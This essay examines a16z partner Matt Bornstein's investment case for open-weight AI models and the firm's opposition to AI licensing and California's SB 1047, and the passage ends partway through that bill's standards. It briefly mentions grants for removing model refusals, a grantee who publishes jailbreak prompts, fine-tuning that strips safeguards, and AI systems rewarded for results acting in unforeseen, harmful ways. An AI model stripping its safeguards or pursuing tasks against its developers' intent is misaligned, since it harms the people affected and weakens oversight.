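# Matt Bornstein's investment case for open AI models and Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to AI regulation

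## Matt Bornstein, Andreessen Horowitz and open-weight models

Matt Bornstein is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm usually called a16z. He invests in artificial intelligence and data systems, and has co-written some of the firm's best-known articles on the economics of AI. Part of that work concerns open-weight models. An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

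The firm is also a prominent opponent of AI regulation in the United States. Its partners have argued against government licences for AI models and against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, partly on the grounds that such rules would damage open models. Safety advocates respond that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its weights are public. The dispute continued in 2026, when Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, gave an interview on what the firm described as "the growing push to restrict open models".

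This history includes a business argument, about who will make money from AI and whether open models help startups do so, and a legal one, about how to regulate AI. Someone could accept the business argument and still want licences for the most capable models. At a16z, mostly different people have made the two arguments.

### Bornstein's career and investments

Bornstein has a mathematics degree from Brown University and an MBA from Harvard. According to his a16z biography, he worked in business operations at LinkedIn, at the seed-stage investor Blumberg Capital, and at two "(very small) bootstrapped startups", meaning companies that grew without outside investors. On 21 January 2026, Martin Casado, who runs the infrastructure team to which Bornstein belongs, announced his promotion to general partner in the post *Matt Bornstein* (Casado, 2026). General partners are the senior investors who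 choose a firm's deals and share in its profits. Casado wrote that Bornstein had been chief technology officer of both startups and had joined a16z more than six years earlier. He therefore arrived around 2019, well before ChatGPT, when AI was, in Casado's phrase, "almost working".

"Infrastructure" here means the systems that other software companies build on: databases, cloud services, developer tools and AI models. Casado credits Bornstein with leading the firm's investments in Tabular, a data company that Databricks later bought, and in Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. Bornstein also led or took part in the investments in Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, and Replicate, which runs other people's open models for paying customers and now belongs to Cloudflare. The others in his portfolio, past and present, are Hex, Hedra, Labelbox, Unconventional AI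 and the chatbot company Character.ai.

Among Bornstein's investments, Mistral and Replicate depend directly on open weights. Cursor, however, grew by selling access to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of the data companies would do well whether open or closed models prevailed. His record shows a strong interest in open models, but he invests in AI infrastructure more broadly.

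### How a venture firm makes money

A venture firm pools money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families in a fund, and uses it to buy minority stakes in young companies. It gets the money back when one of those companies lists on the stock market or is bought by a larger one. The firm typically charges its investors around 2% of the fund each year and keeps around 20% of the profit. Most startups return little or nothing, so a few very large successes have to cover the losses on the rest.

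In January 2026 a16z announced more than $15 billion of new funds, including $1.7 billion for infrastructure. *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) puts the total at over 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. To triple the infrastructure money before fees, the team must collect $5.1 billion. If it owned a tenth of one company when that company was sold, and its other investments returned nothing, the company would have to sell for $51 billion.

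Sales on that scale do happen. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* estimated that the two deals were worth over $8 billion to the firm, more than four times the size of its new infrastructure fund. SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares, so part of that figure depends on the SpaceX share price. Venture firms also need such exits to raise their next fund. American firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, down from nearly $223 billion in 2022. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a shortage of exits, because investors wanted their old money back before they committed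 more.

This is why a venture investor cares so much about which layer of an industry keeps the profits. AI is usually divided into chips and cloud computing at the bottom, models in the middle, and applications at the top. Investors can lose money on a technology that changes the world if they back the wrong layer. They look for a moat, their word for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's profits. If three companies own the only good models, they can raise the price they charge application makers, or copy the best applications and sell those themselves. If a dozen good models are free to download, competition pushes the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it, which leaves more profit for applications and for the businesses that host models. In "Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?", Bornstein and colleagues examined where the money in generative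 AI goes.

A firm with large stakes in applications has a financial reason to want plentiful, cheap models. That doesn't show whether its arguments are right, and a16z's interests are more complicated because it says it invests "at every level of the AI stack", including foundation models.

### Weights, and what a company can do with them

Developers train a language model by running vast amounts of text through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. This initial training is expensive. Using the finished weights to produce each answer is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough suitable hardware can do it.

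Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, don't release the weights to the public. Users send requests to servers run by the developer or an approved host, and pay by the amount of text sent and received. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights themselves.

People in the industry often call such models "open source", which blurs a difference between models and software. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it. A model's weights are more like the finished program than the source code, because they let a user run and alter the model but do not show how to make it again. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, decided in 2024 that an open-source AI model must also come with its code and detailed information about its training data. Many downloadable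 models do not meet that standard, and some also restrict use. Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023 only to researchers, under a restricted licence.

Within weeks of LLaMA's release, a group at Stanford University used it to produce a model named Alpaca. They took the smallest LLaMA and trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Training an existing model further, to change its behaviour or fit it to a task, is called fine-tuning. The group got the examples from one of OpenAI's closed models, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The project cost them less than $600. Fine-tuning of this kind requires a copy of the model's weights, but distillation requires only access to the other model's answers, so closed models can be distilled too.

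The company Cursor is an example. Its early product let programmers switch between models from several AI companies, and critics dismissed it as a reseller. In 2025 one of its suppliers, Anthropic, released a rival product, Claude Code, and Cursor had to compete with companies whose models its product depended on. According to *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (Wang, Bornstein and Casado, 2026), Cursor responded by training its own models. It based Composer 2, released in spring 2026, on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave it extensive further training that specialised it for coding and drew on what Cursor had learned from its users.

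A paid service would not have allowed that. Some closed developers sell a limited form of fine-tuning, but the customer never holds the resulting weights, and the seller can change the price or retire the model. The big developers' terms of service also generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one. With downloaded weights, Cursor could retrain the model as much as it liked, keep the result, and run it wherever hardware was cheap.

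Wang and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer 2 beat Anthropic and OpenAI on performance for the price. They were investors in Cursor and wrote as it was being sold, so the claim needs some caution. Open weights spared Cursor the cost of building a base model from nothing but did not make it independent. By the same account, it still ran short of computing power and solved that problem by selling itself to a company with some of the largest data centres in the world.

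The same freedom worries safety researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat open-weight models, makes the two central points, that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A closed developer that finds criminals using its model can quickly block their accounts or change the model. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

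### The AI Canon

In May 2023 Bornstein co-wrote *AI Canon*, a16z's reading list on modern AI. beSpacific's notice of the list credits Derrick Harris, Bornstein and Guido Appenzeller. The list's introduction describes it as the resources the firm had "relied on to get smarter about modern AI", meant for experts who could not keep up and beginners who did not know where to start.

The list has 96 entries. It starts with gentle introductions, followed by university courses and technical explainers, then practical guides to building products on language models. A market analysis section contains nine of the firm's own articles. Landmark research accounts for 45 entries, from the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to work on images, video, music and proteins. Open models get a fair amount of coverage. LLaMA is described in the notes as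 the model that "(almost) started an open-source LLM revolution", and OpenAI's GPT-4 report as known mostly for how little it reveals.

There is no section on safety or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). About ten entries touch on either, on a generous count. Four cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. Another is Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, where an AI system does much of the judging. The rest are a post on prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in text that a model will read), an essay on why chatbots slip into unwanted "alter egos", the GPT-4 report, and two broad surveys that discuss risk.

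The notes on these entries present human feedback mainly as the step that made language models usable by ordinary customers, and recommend the essay on alter egos "mostly for its deep dive on the theory of LLM prompting". They treat alignment research as a way to make better products. That emphasis is natural in a list for people who want to build things, and it doesn't establish that the three authors had a settled view of AI risk. The list does show that, in the same month that the US Senate was discussing whether to license AI, they considered AI risk far from central to what a newcomer to the field should read.

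### What a licensing regime would require

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the government's permission before training or releasing certain models. The rules must specify which models need a licence, what a developer must do to get one, and when the regulator may revoke it.

The most public call for licensing came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. In September two members of that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents, and the body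 could audit them. The framework never became law. SB 1047, proposed the following year, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models without requiring a licence.

Altman's request for licences made some people suspicious. Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Licensing is a classic way to do this, because a rich company can afford to comply more easily than a new one.

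The effect of a licence requirement on open-weight models depends on its conditions. Mandatory testing before release would affect open and closed developers in much the same way. But requiring developers to monitor how people use a model, or to withdraw it if something goes wrong, would in practice ban open-weight models, because their developers cannot do either with copies on other people's machines.

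### Who speaks for the firm

Bornstein's signed work is mostly about markets and developers. On law and policy, other people do most of the talking:

- Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009 and set its political line. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, declared that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", by which they mean startups.
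- Martin Casado founded the networking company Nicira, one of the firm's early investments, and joined as a general partner in 2016, as Andreessen (2016), in *Martin Casado*, announced. He speaks on both technology and regulation.
- Anjney Midha arrived as a general partner in July 2023, in the words of Casado (2023), in *Anjney Midha*, "to lead our growing AI efforts". He no longer holds that post. By mid-2026 a16z's *Anjney Midha* page had him as a venture partner with a seat on Mistral's board, and in October Murawczyk (2026), in *The Spinodal Moment*, introduced him as a former general partner and the founder of AMP, a company that works to widen access to computing power. He was also an early personal investor in Anthropic, a closed developer.
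- Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a former federal prosecutor, is the chief legal and policy officer. According to a16z's *Jai Ramaswamy* page he oversees government affairs as well as legal work and compliance.

Andreessen Horowitz prints a notice under its articles that the views in them "are those of the individual a16z personnel quoted" and not those of a16z Capital Management, its registered investment adviser. The firm also says there that some of the information comes from companies its funds have invested in, and that it has not independently checked that information.

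Much of this notice is standard legal protection for an investment adviser, and it does not prove that the firm has no position. Readers can fairly treat a statement as the firm's policy when both founders sign it, it uses "we" throughout, and it appears on the firm's own site. The notice matters more for work by individual authors. An article by Bornstein on the costs of AI does not commit the firm to a view of SB 1047, and an essay by Andreessen on the dangers of regulation is not evidence of what Bornstein thinks about AI risk.

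## Bornstein's investment case for open models

Bornstein has made his case for open models piecemeal, in a long essay on the AI market, several announcements of investments and grants, and a few podcasts. He shares credit with colleagues for almost all of it, so readers usually cannot tell which ideas were his.

In January 2023, seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) published *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, an essay about which companies would end up with the profits from generative AI. They had spent a year talking to dozens of startup founders and managers at large companies, and they tentatively concluded that nobody had a secure hold on those profits.

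### Following $100 through the industry

They found that, of the industry's three layers, infrastructure (chips and cloud computing) was earning the most. Applications were growing quickly but struggled to keep customers, and model developers had little revenue despite their fame.

Bornstein and colleagues offered some "very rough" numbers. Application companies spent 20–40% of their revenue on inference and on fine-tuning models for particular customers. Some paid cloud providers directly and others paid model developers, who spent about half of their own revenue on cloud computing. If all the money goes through model developers, $100 from an application's customers divides like this:

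| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Application company spends on inference and fine-tuning | $20 | $40 |
| Model developer passes on to the cloud | $10 | $20 |
| Model developer keeps for everything else | $10 | $20 |
| Application company keeps for everything else | $80 | $60 |

This is the source of their guess that clouds received 10–20% of the industry's revenue. The guess is probably a little low, because an application company that rents its own machines pays the cloud the full $20–40. It also leaves out training. Startups building their own models had raised billions of dollars and spent as much as 80–90% of their early rounds with cloud providers. That may explain how infrastructure could take most of the money in the industry while receiving a fifth or less of sales, since much of the money came from investors rather than customers.

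Using the same numbers, suppose an application company pays a closed developer $30 of its $100 in revenue, and the developer spends $15 of that on computing. If an equally good open model appears, hosting companies that never paid to train it can offer it for little more than the cost of computing. The application company's bill falls towards $15, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) rises from 70% towards 85%. The company may not keep the saving, though. Its competitors can use the same model, and Bornstein and colleagues had found many applications hard to tell apart, so customers might get much of the saving through lower prices.

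### The claim that nobody had a moat

Bornstein and two colleagues wrote, "There don't appear, today, to be any systemic moats in generative AI." Competitors at each layer relied on much the same technology. Applications used similar models, and developers trained those models on similar data with similar designs. Cloud providers rented out the same chips, and chip companies relied on the same factories. Some companies had more money, more chips or a bigger sales force, but the three investors thought such advantages rarely lasted.

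This claim fits Nvidia poorly and works better for models and applications. In the same essay they credited Nvidia with "strong moats" built through decades of chip design, its software and its popularity with academics. They also called infrastructure as a whole "seemingly defensible".

Bornstein and colleagues argued that once open models were good enough and had enough community support, "proprietary alternatives may find it hard to compete". They inferred this from the example of Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI had given away the main versions of the model, and other people had quickly built interfaces, hosting services and fine-tuning methods around it.

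One image model is weak evidence for that. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a good home computer, unlike the largest language models. People also choose pictures partly by taste, so they may still prefer a slightly weaker image model, whereas a slightly weaker coding model leaves more bugs. Closed image models were also doing fine. According to a note at the end of the essay, all its illustrations came from Midjourney, a closed competitor of Stable Diffusion.

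The argument also poses a problem for investors in open-model developers, because free weights push down the price a developer can charge. Anyone may host the model without spending the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training could cost. Bornstein and colleagues expected developers to earn money from hosting, and perhaps from fine-tuning contracts with large companies. They also warned of "graduation risk", meaning that an application company that grows large has good reason to build or host its own model. Many model developers depended on a few such customers for most of their revenue.

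In *Open Models and Maturation*, a podcast and accompanying post from May 2024, Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris (2024) discussed whether better data could protect a model developer from competition. Appenzeller thought licensed text would not. Developers wanted to train on about 50 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and at 150,000 tokens a book, even one trillion would take almost seven million books. Bornstein said growth at most AI companies followed "kind of a sawtooth pattern", shooting up after an impressive release and then flattening. If he was right, a model developer has to keep producing better models to keep growing, and for the next two years the leading closed developers did so.

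### Mistral and the comparison with Linux

The second argument is that AI, like other software, improves when a large community can work on it. Bornstein, Anjney Midha and Rajko Radovanovic, a colleague on the infrastructure team, made it in *Investing in Mistral*, the December 2023 post announcing a16z's investment in the French developer. They pointed out that most core computing systems are now open source, including Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. They argued that no single team of engineers can foresee every need or catch every bug but a large community can, and that such a community builds infrastructure that is "cheaper, faster, and safer".

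But AI models differ from Linux in how people repair them. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can find the lines responsible in the source code and propose a correction. The maintainers check it and add it to the next version, and every user benefits. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a user who finds a fault usually can't tell which ones cause it. They can fine-tune their own copy until the fault goes away, but this may change other behaviour too, and the developer can't simply add the result to the original as it would a few lines of code.

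Developers also rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to trace a fault to it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

Part of the comparison holds. Bornstein, Midha and Radovanovic acknowledged that Mistral's community mostly worked on existing models rather than training new ones. It tested them, fine-tuned them, compressed them to run on cheaper hardware and attacked them to find weaknesses. The programs that run models are ordinary software, and people improve them just as they improve Linux. This is good support for "cheaper" and "faster".

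The claim that open models are "safer" is harder to defend. In software, "safer" usually means fewer crashes and security holes, which outside testers can help with. In AI, it often also means that a model refuses to help people do harm. The Mistral post lists efficiency and "less restrictive filtering" among the advantages of the company's models. Many developers would agree, since filters also block harmless requests from novelists and security researchers. But making models safer in the second sense may require more restrictions.

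Mistral has not always released the weights of its best models. In February 2024, two months after the post, it launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, only as a paid service. In December 2025 it published the weights of the successor, Mistral Large 3, under a licence that permits commercial use, but it has kept other models closed. a16z's investment was therefore never purely a bet on open weights.

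### The grants

In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (August 2023), Bornstein and Radovanovic announced grants from Andreessen Horowitz for people who were improving open models but could not afford to continue. Fine-tuning alone takes a lot of expensive computing, and the cost rises as models grow. The firm took no stake in return, so that recipients could work "without the pressure to generate financial returns".

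Bornstein and Radovanovic's list of useful work included making models run on weaker machines, researching security problems and "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs". "Censorship" here covers any refusal that fine-tuning can remove, from refusing to write a violent scene in a novel to refusing to help with a weapon, and they did not distinguish between the two.

The first batch of grants included many projects to fine-tune language models. For the second, Bornstein and Radovanovic chose mainly tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models, and work on visual AI (*Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, 2023).

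*Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) named the eight recipients of the third round of grants in June 2025. Several of them studied what the most advanced models could do, whether open or closed. SWE-Bench tests models on real software problems, and ARC Prize tests reasoning with puzzles that are hard to solve from memory. Another grant went to Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing prompts that get models to ignore their safeguards. Publishing these prompts can help developers find weaknesses, but it also shows others how to exploit them.

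One early grant led to an investment. The first went to the team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models.

### Inferact and models that are "good enough"

As a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. These results take up a lot of memory. Earlier programs typically set aside one continuous block of memory for each request, and much of that block stayed empty. vLLM splits the results into small pieces and puts them wherever there is room, so the same chip can serve more people at once.

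In January 2026, several maintainers of vLLM launched a company, Inferact, to build a commercial product on it while continuing to develop the free version. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, another venture firm, led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026).

In *Investing in Inferact*, Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) explained why they thought a free program could support such a company. More than 2,000 people had contributed to vLLM, and at any moment it was running on at least 400,000 AI chips. Every new model has to work on every kind of chip, so twenty models and ten kinds of chip make 200 combinations. They also expected demand for inference to grow very quickly, because AI agents were taking more steps per task and producing more text at each step. If both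 numbers double, the computing required roughly quadruples.

They argued more broadly that AI's main bottleneck was moving from training to inference. They wrote that "the models now really are good enough" for a large and growing class of applications, and that application companies no longer had to wait for the big laboratories' next release.

This updates the argument from Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't by itself favour open models. The improvements they described came from "the major AI labs", and one of their examples was a feature of ChatGPT. Open models benefit only if they improve faster than customers' needs grow. A company sorting invoices can switch to an open model as soon as one does the job reliably, but a company that competes on the quality of its software may always want the best model available, even when an open model is nearly as good.

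Mozilla measured the gap between open and closed models in September 2026. The four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader, at 60% of the price. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month delay means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. When a closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, an open one can manage about seven hours, which is plenty for many businesses. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, though its report also covers the weaknesses of open models.

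### Cursor tests the argument

Coding customers turned out to want the best models. In *Investing in Cursor*, Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (August 2024) praised the company for knowing what it did not need to do, such as "training a new foundation model". They expected many programmers to use other companies' models through Cursor as those models improved.

Two years later Wang and colleagues, including Bornstein, described what had gone wrong with that plan. They wrote that letting programmers switch between models is less attractive once a couple of developers hold a "clear and massive lead" in coding and choose to subsidise their own products. Two of the group had found no systemic moats in 2023, so this was a large concession.

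Cursor "graduated" much as the 2023 essay had predicted, launching its first Composer model in October 2025. In January 2026 its chief executive told staff that they had to match the best coding models, and Cursor released three new versions by late spring. Within hours of Composer 2's launch, a developer discovered that it was built on a Kimi model, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, welcomed Cursor's use of its model.

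Tomasz Tunguz, also a venture investor, wrote that Composer 2 nearly matched the best models at an eighth of the price. But he based that fraction on the price of Kimi K2.5 itself, which was $0.60 per million input tokens against $5.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, and not on what Cursor charged or spent. He explained the choice of a Chinese model more convincingly, noting that leading American open models were eight months old on average and Chinese ones seven weeks.

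The 2024 post was right, then, that Cursor did not need to train a foundation model from scratch. Wang and colleagues gave much of the credit for Composer to Cursor's data on how programmers worked. Appenzeller's point about books does not apply to this data, because competitors can't find it on the internet.

The terms of the sale to SpaceX suggest how short of computing power Cursor was. SpaceX first took only an option to buy the company, and would have paid $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in computing if it had declined to buy. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, ethanding took a gloomier view than a16z, arguing that a company growing that fast did not have to sell and that its founders sold because they thought staying independent was too risky.

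In *Old Moats for New Models*, the business-school economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj separate two questions: whether a company can keep others from using its inventions, and whether it controls other things a competitor would need, such as specialised infrastructure. Open weights help competitors with the first problem but not the second, so an established company can still ration access to computing or customers. Bornstein and colleagues included money and chips in their 2023 list of ordinary moats, but they were probably wrong to expect these two to wear away easily.

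### Usage and revenue in 2026

The forecast about closed models has done badly by financial measures. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A share price reflects hopes about future profits, which may turn out to be wrong, but this one suggests investors thought free alternatives were very unlikely to drive Anthropic out of business.

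Activant Capital, another investment firm, found that open models processed the most text on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Stripe agreed to buy, but that revenue was concentrated in closed models. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate open models' share of the wider market, because its customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and the figures leave out everything that people buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

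Casado, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, now expects this division to last. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter, he predicted in 2026 that the laboratories would keep 80% of the money and lose 60% of the usage. If that leaves them with 40% of usage, they would earn about six times as much per unit of usage as everyone else. Proprietary models would then be far from struggling to compete. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson likewise thought the leading laboratories would be fine, though he wanted more American open models.

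Competition from open models can still lower prices. Krohn's *Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off "a pricing skirmish" among the big American laboratories. *Kimi*, an analysis by the venture firm Wing, assumed an inference market of about $250 billion a year by 2030, with gross margins of 80% for closed models and 45% for companies that host open ones. That 35-point difference would be worth nearly $90 billion a year. Wing expected the money to go to hosting, computing and chips if customers switched to open models. This would suit an investor in Inferact but is less encouraging for application companies.

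K3 also shows why a developer might give away an expensive model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Other companies could then run K3 for the customers Moonshot couldn't serve, and the model would spread further.

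But Moonshot earns nothing from those customers unless its licence requires the hosts to pay. On a16z's podcast in August 2026, Bornstein and his colleague Elena Burger talked with Simon Mo, Inferact's chief executive, about K3's economics and the move from Apache 2, which allows free commercial use, to "commercial terms". In its summary, a16z attributed the view that the gap between open and closed models is "rapidly disappearing" to Mo, not Bornstein. Mo's company benefits when more people run open models.

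By December, the researcher Nathan Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were comparing open licences with revenue-sharing ones in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). Under a revenue-sharing licence, a company that hosts a model pays the model's developer a share of its revenue. This could help pay for the next model, but it would also make open models more expensive to use. The 2023 argument relied on hosts being able to offer open models without paying for their training.

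## The firm's case against licensing and SB 1047

In their 2023 essay, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado found no lasting natural advantages in generative AI. Licensing could create an artificial advantage, because licence holders would face fewer new competitors. If the licence conditions ruled out open weights, they would also face no free competitors. An investor who expects models to be cheap and plentiful therefore has good reason to oppose licensing.

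That link is an inference from Bornstein's economics, not an argument he made in the essay. His August 2023 post with Radovanovic announcing the firm's grants echoes the title of Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published two months earlier. But Midha and Ramaswamy, not Bornstein, made the firm's main statements on SB 1047.

### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen published the essay three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licences. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Of the five fears about AI he considers, he accepts only that it will help bad people do bad things. He does not accept that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, or worsen inequality.

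He calls the first fear a category error because it treats AI like a living thing. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, he argues, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near.

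Andreessen is right that an AI system need not have an animal's drives, but it could be dangerous without them. A chess program is not alive and does not want to win, yet it beats people who are trying hard to stop it. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding results, and a system rewarded for finishing a task may do so in ways they did not foresee or want. If it can also run code and spend money, it can do harm without any feeling towards its victims.

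In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, published a week after the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to the word "control". He called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and said a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Ordinary programs often surprise their authors, and nobody writes a model's weights by hand. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden in an open letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its answers, had been "resolved". According to Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a leading researcher in that field at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus", and Casado later retracted the letter's claim.

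Patel's objection shows that dangerous AI is possible, not that it is likely, so Andreessen's request for a test is fair. Developers can partly meet it by checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. SB 1047 would have required tests of this kind. Andreessen also weakens his comparison of AI to a toaster later in the essay, where he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

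Other investors disagreed with him too. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from the venture firm Point Nine, accepted all the benefits he listed but not his dismissal of the danger.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation by comparing it to Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, made fortunes once legal sales stopped. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a small group of suppliers and shielded them from startups and open source.

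He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. But the law didn't necessarily cause their growth, and several of them had already expanded in 2008 by buying failing competitors.

Compliance costs are better evidence for regulatory capture. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would take half the budget of a company that spends $10 million, but a thousandth of the budget of one that spends $5 billion. Andreessen and Horowitz made this argument about startups in general in 2024, saying that established companies put up "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers, but how much depends on where they set the threshold.

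Andreessen concedes that bad motives do not make an argument wrong, but he suggests that people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen himself gets richer as AI succeeds. Disqualifying safety researchers for having a financial interest would also disqualify venture investors.

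At the end of the essay, Andreessen proposes that big companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, and that there be "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He also calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and wants America to win. He does not discuss how unrestricted open source fits with that aim, although Chinese developers can download open American weights.

### Rules for uses instead of models

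The firm's alternative is to punish people who do harm with AI and leave the development of models mostly alone. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already a crime. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. Midha went further in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) and called for "zero liability at the model layer".

In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z later set out nine proposals for Congress. Enforcement agencies would look for gaps in existing law, and new laws would address marginal risk. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish some basic facts:

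- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

The public would not learn from any of these whether a model is dangerous. The firm does suggest that a federal office could test models for abilities that matter to national security, including "the ability to evade human control". In 2023 Andreessen had dismissed as superstition the idea that AI might turn on people.

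The roadmap would also divide AI regulation between Congress and the states. Congress would take the lead on how developers build models, because models cross state lines. States would keep their laws against harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination, and their courts would still hear claims for damages. Such a federal law would override state rules on model development, including safety duties like those in SB 1047. Since a16z asks for few federal duties to replace them, developers would probably face fewer rules overall.

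Punishing misuse works well for most crimes. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, the police can look for the fraudster, a court can order repayment, and the developer could hardly have foreseen that particular fraud. Punishment works less well when the harm is too large for anyone to repay, when the offender doesn't fear prison, or when a system causes damage that no user intended. In such cases, governments often regulate both the product and its use. For example, they prosecute poisoners and restrict who can buy certain poisons.

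The firm's position has been steady. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, June 2026), a discussion of AI's effect on the economy, Andreessen again named regulation among the main barriers to progress.

### What SB 1047 would have done

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which from June meant models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, write a safety plan, and test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

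The bill came closest to requiring a licence in June. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes proposed amendments that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. Later versions of the bill required a yearly audit instead.

Legislators kept changing the text, and some of the dispute came from people describing different versions:

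| | 16 May 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same, until 2027 |
| When a fine-tuned model stops being the original developer's responsibility | No set limit | Fine-tuning uses over 25% of the original computing | Fine-tuning uses at least 3×10^25 operations and costs over $10 million |
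| Certification under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No |

### Did developers have to prove their models were safe?

On 19 June 2024, Midha said developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes in the bill. He called this an impossible standard.

Midha's description did not match the standard at that date. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended two weeks earlier, required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A capability also counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The description was closer to the May wording, but even that included the word "reasonably".

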